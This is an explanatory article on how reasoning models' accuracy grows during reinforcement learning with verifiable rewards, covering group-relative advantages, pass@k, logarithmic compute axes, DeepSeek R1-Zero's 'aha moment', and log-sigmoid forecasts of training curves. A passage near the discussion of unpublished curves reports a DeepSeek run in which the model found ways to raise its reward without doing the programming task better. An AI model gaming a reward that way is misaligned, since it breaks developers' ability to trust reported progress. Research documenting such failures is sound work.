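# How reasoning models improve during reinforcement learning: gradual gains and sudden jumps

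## What is a reasoning model, and what would count as gradual improvement?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The best-known early examples are OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released a few months later. On a hard mathematics problem, such a model may write thousands of words of reasoning, including false starts and corrections, before it gives an answer.

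*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of training. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, little by little until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning on example answers often follows. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a test suite, scores the model's own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The base model is the model before this reinforcement learning begins.

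Sources disagree about how accuracy grows during that last stage. In a chart caption, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's performance "smoothly improves" with more training. But *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simplified reasoning task, derives conditions under which the same kind of training stalls on a plateau and then improves abruptly. The difference matters in practice because developers and regulators test models at intervals, and a jump could happen between two tests. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI systems appear to gain new abilities at certain thresholds, and that the exact scope and nature of those abilities are unpredictable.

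### One training step

Reinforcement learning repeats a short cycle thousands of times. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this cycle for R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Each step began with 32 questions. The model wrote 16 rollouts (complete attempts at a problem) for each question, or 512 per step. The run lasted 10,400 steps.

The 16 rollouts on one question differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens. One rollout may therefore start with algebra and another with a guess, and some reach the right answer while others fail.

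A checker then gives each rollout a score of 1 if the result is correct and 0 otherwise. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of test cases. The checker does not assess the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the correct answers to the hardest problems their models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For the model after reinforcement learning, 23 of 25 such problems had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. This suggests that correct final answers are a fair but imperfect proxy for correct reasoning.

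Next, the training program compares each score with the average for the same question. The difference is the group-relative advantage:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, and mean(r) is the average score of all the rollouts on that question. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, so the average is 2/8 = 0.25. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Because the method subtracts the average from each score, the advantages always add up to zero, and only rollouts that score above the average get a positive one.

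Finally, the update changes the weights so that every token of a correct rollout becomes somewhat more probable in its context and every token of a wrong rollout somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantage. All tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, so useless steps in a successful attempt become more probable along with the decisive ones. Most versions of the algorithm also limit how much a single update can change the probabilities. The next training step then starts from the updated model.

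DeepSeek's version divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, that deviation is about 0.43, so the two values become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, leave out the division because they argue that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. The choice may matter less than their objection suggests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found similar performance with the division, without it, and with a variant that uses the standard deviation of the whole batch.

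If all 8 rollouts fail, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. If all 8 succeed, every advantage is again 0, so the question still contributes nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't improve a base model that never produces a correct answer, because there is no signal to learn from.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

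A reasoning model samples its answers, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Each problem therefore has a pass rate p, also called pass@1, which is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Most people use "accuracy" to mean a model's average pass@1 over a set of problems.

A more generous measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

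pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three programming problems for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The formula turns those rates into the following values.

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Middling | 0.17 | 0.84 | above 0.99 |
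| Hard | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The bottom row is the average of the values above it. Putting the average pass rate of 0.36 into the formula instead would give a pass@10 of about 0.99, far above the true 0.63, because doing well on the easy problem doesn't make the hard one easier. A similar error can occur when estimating pass@k from a small sample. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, putting the observed rate of 0.25 into the formula gives a pass@4 of 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and count combinations instead. Of the 70 ways to choose 4 attempts out of 8, 15 contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

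The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the runs that Yue and colleagues examined, pass@1 rose during training while pass@256 fell. The models became more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but lost the ability to solve some that they had solved only rarely. Whether such a model has improved depends on how many attempts its user can make and whether there is a way to identify the correct one.

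Pass@k also gives the chance that a group of k rollouts in a training step includes at least one correct one. For a question with a pass rate of 0.005 and a group of 16, that chance is 1 − 0.995^16, or about 8%, so the model learns nothing from the question roughly twelve of every thirteen times it comes up in training.

Calling a problem "unsolved" can also be misleading. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its pass rate is below about 0.023. The hard Codex problem would produce such a run of failures slightly more than half the time. So a measured success rate can stay at zero for a thousand steps while the true pass rate grows but remains too small for the test to detect.

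### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

Published training curves usually plot accuracy against RL compute, the computation spent on reinforcement learning. Researchers measure it in steps, arithmetic operations or GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). OpenAI's o1 chart, like many others, has a logarithmic compute axis, on which every tenfold increase in compute covers the same distance, whether from 100 to 1,000 GPU-hours or from 1,000 to 10,000.

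If a model gains 10 points of accuracy with every tenfold increase in compute, its growth is log-linear. Its accuracy forms a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and a curve that rises steeply and then flattens on an ordinary one. The gain is steady for each tenfold increase, but each extra point takes more compute than the last. If the first 10 points take 900 additional GPU-hours, the next 10 take 9,000.

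The logarithmic axis also changes how sudden a rise looks, depending on when in the run it occurs, so anyone who calls a rise abrupt has to state the scale. A rise that takes 2,000 GPU-hours near the start of a run, from 100 to 2,100, spans about 1.3 tenfold intervals and looks gradual. A rise of the same duration from 8,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours spans about a tenth of one interval and looks sudden.

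Counting in steps does not remove the problem, because steps vary in how much computation they take. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's rollouts grew longer throughout training, so a thousand steps late in the run took more computation than a thousand steps early on.

### Three questions under one name

Whether a reasoning model improves gradually may depend on whether we look at a single problem, a benchmark or a series of products.

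During one training run, the pass rate on a single problem might rise slowly from 0.1 to 0.9 over thousands of steps, or it might stay near zero and then rise suddenly. Telling these patterns apart requires many attempts at the same problem at many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments in training.

Developers more often report an average over a benchmark within a run. Khatri and colleagues used a held-out set of 1,000 problems, which were kept out of training to measure progress, and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 steps. The average pass rate each time gave them one point on the curve. Such an average can hide large differences between tests. In the training of *iCoder-27B* (2026), a model for industrial programming, the mean over six sets of tests rose from 45.8% at step 20 to 54.3% at step 160. Accuracy rose by 26 points on KernelBench,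 which asks for complete optimised programs, but by only 2.9 on VerilogEval, a set of shorter hardware-design problems on which the model already did well.

A rising average also hides losses, because the rise is the gains minus the losses. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of checkpoints from one run and counted the validation problems that the earlier checkpoint could solve and the later one could not. The share was often above 10% and reached 35% for some pairs far apart in the run.

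Comparing released models does not show whether improvement during reinforcement learning was gradual. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and that o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. These scores are only two endpoints, and the 62-point difference between them may also reflect changes in pretraining, data and permitted length of reasoning. The debate over "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined by comparing models of different sizes, also concerns separate models rather than the course of one reinforcement learning run.

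### Smooth is one thing, predictable another

A curve is smooth if it has no abrupt change. It is predictable if someone who has seen the earlier part can forecast the later part. Writers on AI often treat the two as one property, and the vocabulary makes this easy to do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), for example, quotes a definition of emergence from the researchers Rogers and Luccioni that includes both the "sharpness" of new abilities and their "unpredictability".

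Whether improvement looks smooth depends on how often researchers test the model. If they test it every 100 steps, a rise that takes 5 steps and a rise that takes 95 can produce the same two points on a graph, as long as each happens between consecutive tests. A claim that a run improved smoothly therefore doesn't rule out sudden jumps between tests.

Even a smooth curve can lead to a wrong forecast. Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model whose reward on its training problems kept rising for more than 700 steps, but its accuracy on problems from outside the training set stopped improving at around step 140. The change was not abrupt, yet extrapolating from the first hundred steps would have given the wrong forecast. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that some training methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. They could forecast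 the later course of stable runs, but their fits were steadier when they excluded the earliest part of training, usually about the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined tasks on which accuracy stays near chance for weaker models and then rises steeply. It could often forecast where the rise would come using only models that scored slightly above chance. This result comes from comparing models and may not carry over to a single training run, but it shows that a steep rise can be forecast if some other quantity changes steadily while accuracy stays flat. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that this gives warning only if the forecaster identifies the right quantity before the rise.

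## What do the published training runs show?

The public first heard the claim that reasoning models improve smoothly when OpenAI announced o1. The company published two scatter plots of the model's pass@1 on AIME against the logarithm of compute. One plot covers the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other covers the compute the model used while working out an answer. In both, pass@1 rises as compute grows.

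A training run mixes the two ways of raising accuracy that the plots show separately. Reinforcement learning often makes a model write longer chains of thought, so a later checkpoint may also use more compute on each answer. Some of the rise in a training curve can therefore come from longer chains of thought.

OpenAI gives no compute figures in the announcement, so readers can't tell whether the dots span a tenfold increase or a thousandfold one. It also doesn't say whether the dots are checkpoints from a single run or the results of several.

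The measured improvement also depends on the test. OpenAI reported scores for both o1 and an early version called o1-preview. AIME accuracy rose from 44.6% for o1-preview to 74.4% for o1. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 73.3% to 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI doesn't explain how the training of the two versions differed, but a curve drawn on GPQA would probably have looked much flatter than the one it published. Small differences on AIME also deserve little weight. For example, OpenAI reports 12% for GPT-4o in the main text but 9.3% in the appendix.

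### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, step by step

DeepSeek published much more about its own run. *DeepSeek-R1* plots R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME against the number of training steps. Average pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote over several attempts raised the final figure to 86.7%. *Nature* later published a version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement that gives the average human competitor's score as 37.8%. The supplement also reports that the run used 101,000 GPU-hours, which works out at roughly 10 per step.

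R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times in 10,400 steps, so a typical question came up once or twice. That is too few for the training record to show how the pass rate on a single question changed over the run.

The supplement reports accuracy on 500 problems from MATH by difficulty level. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy quickly reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. On level 4 it rose from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%. The later gains therefore came mainly from hard problems. Small differences between levels mean little, because level 1 contains only 43 problems and a single answer changes its accuracy by more than two percentage points.

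DeepSeek also reports a "significant jump" in both accuracy and response length during the run. The jump came when the company doubled the cap on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, after the first 8,200 steps.

Raising the cap at that point could have increased accuracy in two ways. An attempt that hits the cap usually ends before the model has written a final answer, so it scores zero however good the reasoning was. A higher cap lets some of those attempts finish, which raises accuracy immediately without any change in the weights. It also changes what the model can learn afterwards, because long attempts that used to fail now sometimes earn a reward. Testing the checkpoint from step 8,200 under both caps would separate the two effects. If most of the jump appeared in that test, it would reflect the higher cap more than a sudden gain in ability.

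Either way, DeepSeek's engineers caused the jump by changing a setting, and they knew when it would come. A training curve can therefore jump because of a setting unrelated to how the model learns.

### The "aha moment"

DeepSeek also claimed that a new kind of behaviour appeared during the run. It described an "aha moment", when the model's use of the word "wait" suddenly increased and its reasoning changed distinctly. In an excerpt printed in the paper, an intermediate checkpoint working on an algebra problem begins squaring both sides of an equation, then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again.

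The evidence for this claim is two word counts in the *Nature* supplement. For the first, three people listed words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry". The number of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. The second count covers only "wait", which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

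Both counts are hard to interpret. The list includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long argument, and longer answers contain more of every word. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 MATH questions and found that the average length of correct answers had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and that of incorrect answers from 1,039 to 8,206, about an eightfold increase in both cases. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's counts came from different questions, but reflective words may not have become more frequent per page of text. The spike in "wait" came at about the same time as the length cap doubled, so it is hard to attribute to a spontaneous discovery.

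Liu and colleagues tested the claim more directly by running DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. Earlier critics had found reflective phrases in other base models, but nobody had checked this one. Its answers already contained passages such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To count such passages, the researchers combined a list of 15 phrases with classifications from a second language model. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. The listed phrases could still produce some, as when an answer contained "check again" only because the model was trying one number after another.

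DeepSeek's description of its training data makes the finding less surprising. The base model learned from web pages and e-books that included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says this exposed it to a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but it is less clear whether this made it more accurate. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. The researchers tested only the finished model, and they explicitly leave open the possibility that reflection helped during training by leading to a wider variety of attempts.

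They also suggest that some of the growth in length is a side effect of DeepSeek's algorithm, which divides the update for each answer by the number of tokens in it. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. If it is 500 tokens long, each token is weighted by −0.0005, but if it is 5,000 tokens long, each is weighted by only −0.00005. The algorithm therefore penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and training can drift towards them. In an experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the original algorithm kept producing longer answers even after gains in reward had slowed. A version without the division largely stopped this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter.

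*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through several series of released checkpoints and argues that reasoning models inherit it from earlier training. Most of those series come from a single training run each, so we can't tell from them how much the pattern would vary across repeated runs.

The evidence supports a modest version of DeepSeek's claim. Training greatly increased the amount of reflective text that R1-Zero produced, and one reflective word became common late in the run. But the model already produced some reflective text before reinforcement learning began, and nobody has shown that the increase in reflection caused the rise in accuracy. Accuracy did rise, as Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero correctly answered most of the MATH questions its base model had got wrong.

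### Muse Spark's smooth curves and changing length

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems grew log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. Accuracy on a held-out set also rose smoothly, which shows that the model hadn't merely memorised answers to the training problems. Meta describes the gains as "smooth, predictable", but the text of the announcement doesn't include accuracy values or step counts for these results, or the name of the held-out set.

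Meta takes the rise in both pass@1 and pass@16 to mean that the model became more reliable without losing diversity in its reasoning. The rise in pass@16 is compatible with the finding by Yue and colleagues that pass@256 fell during training, because 16 attempts will usually miss a rare solution. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, its pass@16 on that problem is about 8% and its pass@256 about 72%. Both would fall to zero if training removed that solution, but gains on other problems, especially ones the model has practised, could easily hide a few such 8-point losses in the average pass@16.

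The length of Muse Spark's reasoning did not rise smoothly, though its accuracy may have. Meta rewarded correct answers and penalised the model for the time it spent on them. On some tests, including AIME, the company reports a "phase transition" in three stages. The model first improved by writing longer chains of thought. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its solutions grew longer again and its performance improved further.

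Meta hasn't published its formula, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, gives one that shows how a penalty can first permit long reasoning and later discourage it. For most of its training, Microsoft subtracted the following amount from the reward for each attempt:

penalty = 0.25 × p × (length of the attempt ÷ maximum length)

Here p is the model's current pass rate on the problem. For an attempt that uses half the maximum length, the penalty is 0.0125 when the pass rate is 0.1 and 0.10, or eight times as much, when it is 0.8. Training therefore rewards brevity only slightly while a problem is hard, and increasingly once the model can usually solve it.

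Something similar might explain the first two stages of Muse Spark's training. The return to longer reasoning is harder to explain, and Meta says only that it improved performance. Perhaps, once the model had shortened its routine work, it could gain more from extra reasoning on the problems it still failed.

Without step counts, we can't tell whether the compression was as abrupt as the term "phase transition" suggests. The term also describes the length of the answers, not their accuracy. The change still matters to anyone who wants to use length as a sign of progress, because Muse Spark's answers became shorter for a time while the model kept its ability to solve the problems, whereas length and accuracy rose together throughout R1-Zero's run.

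### MAI-Thinking-1 and its reasoning traces

Microsoft AI provides the most detailed recent account from a large developer. The company did not train its base model on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, and it tried to remove AI-written text from the pretraining data. It then trained separate specialist models, including one for science, mathematics and competitive programming (the STEM climb) and one for software engineering and tool use (the agentic climb).

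The report opens with three curves. Two show the STEM climb, measured on the 2025 AIME and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The third shows the agentic climb, measured on SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real faults in software projects. Microsoft describes the improvement as log-linear and says it lasted for many thousands of steps.

Each point on the two STEM curves is an average over three adjacent checkpoints, which reduces noise but also makes sudden changes look gradual. The two AIME papers set in a year contain 30 problems in total. With one attempt at each, a score near 50% can have a standard deviation of up to 9 points from chance alone, and averaging three such scores cuts that to about 5. But if accuracy jumped from 40% to 60% between two neighbouring checkpoints, the averaged values would be 40, 47, 53 and 60, and the chart would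 show a steady climb over three intervals. Making more attempts at each problem would reduce the noise without smoothing out the jump. DeepSeek, for example, used 64 attempts per problem when it tested its finished models on AIME.

Microsoft also restarted the STEM run several times, after collapses and when it switched to newer base models. During the climb, it doubled the maximum length of an attempt four times, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. DeepSeek raised its limit once and saw a jump, so Microsoft's averaged curves could look smooth even if smaller jumps followed some of its four increases.

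After training the specialist models separately, Microsoft trained a single model on examples they generated and gave it a final, lighter round of reinforcement learning. The scores Microsoft advertises, such as 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, are for this finished model, so they aren't the endpoints of these curves.

An appendix compares chains of thought from weaker and stronger checkpoints. One AIME problem asks for the sum of the values of k for which a certain function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive points. The weaker checkpoint guessed those points from numbers in the formula and got k values of 40, 152 and 512, which add up to 704, the wrong answer. The stronger checkpoint derived four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, and tested each one. It rejected 512 because one of the two points would have been negative, and correctly answered 240.

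The weaker answer also helps in judging the "aha moment". It contains "Let's verify", and also "Wait" at a point where the model redoes an addition. The model checked its arithmetic but did not question the guesses on which the whole solution rested. Counting reflective words would not distinguish these two kinds of checking. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tries a better measure in its own study of open models, using GPT-4o to label what happens in an answer, such as abandoning a method after finding an error or checking an intermediate result.

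Microsoft gives two more examples from mathematics. In one, the weaker checkpoint simplified a problem about sums of cubes by assuming that different remainders always have different cubes, which was false in that case. The stronger checkpoint worked out which remainders could be cubes. In the other, a problem about placing chips on a grid, the weaker checkpoint wrongly concluded that an empty grid satisfied the conditions and never rechecked this. The stronger checkpoint found that an example contradicted its general argument and tested its reasoning on a grid with a single square.

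In software engineering, the company reports that the model came to run unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) regularly over the course of training. Given the same task, a weaker checkpoint listed the requirements and wrote that they were met, while a stronger one ran the tests. In a second comparison, the weaker checkpoint spent much of its effort on the exact spacing of the text it was editing, while the stronger one examined the code thoroughly before changing anything. This comparison is less convincing because the checkpoints were working on different projects, which may explain some of the contrast.

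These examples make the improvement easier to understand than a score does. They don't show whether it was gradual, because each compares only two checkpoints. Microsoft also chose the excerpts itself and doesn't report how often each behaviour occurred.

### Runs that outsiders can examine

Independent researchers could settle some of these questions if they had the intermediate checkpoints. *BODHI* (2026), a study of how training affects the variety of a model's reasoning, notes that vendors of popular models don't release them. Its researchers therefore trained most of their models themselves and published the intermediate checkpoints. These include pairs with the same starting point, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, for both mathematics and mazes.

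OLMo-3 RL-Zero is another open run, with public checkpoints that extend to at least step 1,900. *Inherited, Not Invented* uses it as one of its main series. The released final model has no documented step number, so the researchers could use it as the last point in the sequence but couldn't plot it at a specific step.

Open experiments have also shown that the measured gain from reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the prompt template, the standard text that surrounds each question. Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with different templates. Before training, the model averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks with no template, 24.2% with the template its makers had designed for it, and 7.9% with the one DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. Given suitable training questions, reinforcement learning brought all three versions to around 40%. The same model could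 therefore appear to gain 7 points with no template or 32 with DeepSeek's. Much of the larger gain would come from recovering an ability that the unfamiliar template had suppressed.

Reward curves in the more recent *Singularity-Bench* (2026) support the same conclusion. AI agents train a model further, and each resulting checkpoint then goes through the same five-hour stage of reinforcement learning, with 88 to 273 updates. Reward rose mainly for checkpoints that started with low reward. For the base model without the agents' training, it rose from 0.002 over the first ten steps to 0.131 over the last ten. Reward was flat or falling for checkpoints that already answered in the expected format, including the three best. The researchers conclude that this stage mostly taught the answer format.

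These runs were far shorter than R1-Zero's, and learning a format can't explain a rise to 77.9% on AIME. But it can explain a steep rise in the first few hundred steps, so the first thing to check after such a rise is how the base model scores with a prompt it can handle.

### The curves that developers don't publish

Developers choose which runs to show, on which tests and over which part of training. Meta writes that large-scale reinforcement learning is "notoriously prone to instability", but it presents only smooth curves. It also withheld most of what outsiders would need to interpret those curves. *Life After Llama*, a review by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the undisclosed details.

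The published training curves are hard to compare because their axes use different units. OpenAI plots results against compute, while DeepSeek and Meta plot them against training steps. Steps also vary in size. Each step in R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts, while Microsoft's batches held 7,040 sequences, each of which could combine several short attempts. The same number of steps may therefore represent many times as much computation in one run as in another.

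DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for its *Nature* paper, which is rare for an AI company, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. The paper's supplement includes a section on unsuccessful attempts and a curve from a run in which the reward kept rising over about 700 steps while accuracy on programming problems fell, because the model had found ways to earn more reward without doing the task better.

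Academic papers occasionally report failed runs too. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The researchers started reinforcement learning from three checkpoints, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. The runs from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints eventually collapsed. If the paper had reported only the 8-pass run, readers would have had no reason to suspect that the other two had failed.

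Collecting runs by a fixed rule, instead of letting their developers choose, can reduce this bias. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of whether language models can forecast training curves, assembled 150 reinforcement learning runs from more than 20 public projects. It selected the runs at random within set limits, and no project supplied more than a quarter of them. The resulting curves vary more than the developers' charts suggest. In 17 of the runs, the measured value stayed constant throughout the part the forecasters had to predict, and in one group of 30 runs, the reward was still rising at the end.

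But the rule also required each run to have completed at least 98% of its planned length, so a run that developers abandoned after it collapsed halfway could not qualify. The collection therefore corrects for the habit of publishing the most attractive curves, but it provides little evidence about how often training fails before it finishes.

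## Can the end of a training run be predicted from its beginning?

Developers have long used formulas that forecast a large pretraining run from smaller ones. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar formula for reinforcement learning, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They propose that the average pass rate on held-out problems follows a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

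R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R0 is the pass rate before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

The table gives the pass rate for two values of B in an invented run with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours.

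| GPU-hours | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 64,000 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

With B = 1, going from 1,000 to 4,000 hours adds about 9 points, and so does going from 4,000 to 16,000. The next fourfold increase adds about 4 points and the one after that about 1. Someone who had only the scores at 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 hours would see a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If extended, that line would cross the ceiling of 0.61 at about 40,000 hours, but the actual run never reaches that ceiling.

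Khatri and colleagues fitted a log-sigmoid curve to each run by trying 71 possible ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 with 100 possible midpoints, finding the best B for each pair, and keeping the combination with the smallest squared error. They also tried a power law, the usual formula in pretraining research, in which the distance to the ceiling shrinks by a fixed proportion each time compute doubles. The power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything, when fitted to one run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 hours onwards. The log-sigmoid curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

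### The test at 100,000 GPU-hours

That run was also the main test of the method. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using their ScaleRL recipe (a set of choices about the training algorithm). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, extended it to 100,000, and compared it with the actual scores. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. This time they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 45,000. In both runs, the later scores were close to the predicted curve.

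The test was less demanding than those distances suggest. With the fitted values for the smaller model (B = 1.70 and Cmid of about 10,900 hours), the formula implies that the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would make about 98% by 100,000. The total gain can't exceed 64.5 points, so the second half of the run could add at most about 3 points. For Scout, the corresponding figures are 90% and 98%, which leaves at most 6 points. A forecast of no further improvement would have been off by no more than these amounts.

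A run with longer attempts, of up to about 32,000 tokens, is more informative. It kept improving for much longer, reaching its midpoint at about 11,300 hours instead of 2,500. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of its compute budget and report that the curve correctly forecast the rest.

They also repeated one ScaleRL run three times to see how much the results varied by chance. The fitted ceilings differed by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 between recipes as noise.

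### A ceiling belongs to a recipe

The ceiling, A, depends on how developers train the model as well as on what the model can learn. Numerical precision is the clearest example. In these experiments, one group of processors generates the attempts and another computes the updates. The two groups run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update formula uses the ratio of those probabilities, and small mismatches can distort it. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups of processors raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

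The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the ScaleRL recipe was in place, although it did help Scout. Removing the other parts of ScaleRL one at a time also left the ceiling within the margin of error, and mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. We therefore can't add up the benefits of separate improvements, because one may already have fixed the problem that another addresses.

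Some changes did move the ceiling of ScaleRL itself, as the fitted values show.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | Midpoint Cmid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts and larger batches both led to better final scores but slower starts. According to these values, the standard run had made about 70% of its gain after 4,000 hours, while the run with longer attempts had made about 12% of its own. A developer who stopped the lower-scoring run at that point would have kept the one with the lower ceiling. Avoiding this mistake is the main practical reason to fit curves. Fitting helps only if the early part of a slow run contains enough information to estimate its ceiling,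 which is harder to estimate than that of a run that has begun to level off.

### The parts of training that the curve leaves out

The fits usually leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which in most of the runs cover about one pass through the training problems. Average reward rises quickly and almost linearly during that time, and less stable recipes often stall early or depart from the curve. For the 100,000-hour run, a fit that included the early hours gave the same ceiling. But a sudden rise near the start of a run would usually fall within the omitted hours, so a good fit is not evidence against one.

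Unstable recipes can also stop following the curve later in training. The study's original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and its version of DeepSeek's recipe did so after about 6,000. Khatri and colleagues link these failures to attempts being cut off at the length limit. In runs with the standard batch size, performance typically fell once 10 to 15% of attempts were cut off, and it didn't recover without intervention. With ScaleRL, the share stayed below 5% for more than nine-tenths of the 8-billion-parameter model's training.

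Another training method, GSPO, several times produced sudden drops mid-run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem for the smaller models but not for Scout.

The formula can't represent any of these collapses, because a log-sigmoid curve with a ceiling above its starting point always rises. It would have forecast further gains if it had been fitted to the first 3,000 hours of the failed baseline. Its predictions therefore depend on the run staying stable, and the forecaster needs another way to judge whether it will.

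### Two laws that fit the same data

Many runs never get far enough to show a ceiling. For these, researchers often use the simpler log-linear law, the pattern that Meta reported for Muse Spark:

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C/Cref)

Here b is the gain for each unit of log compute, and Cref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. As the invented run above shows, an S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so a log-linear law can describe that part well even if the score later levels off at a ceiling.

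Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both laws as approximations to a simplified model of training and tested which one forecasts better. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The scores came from five benchmarks: MATH500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, LiveCodeBench for programming, and ACPBench for planning.

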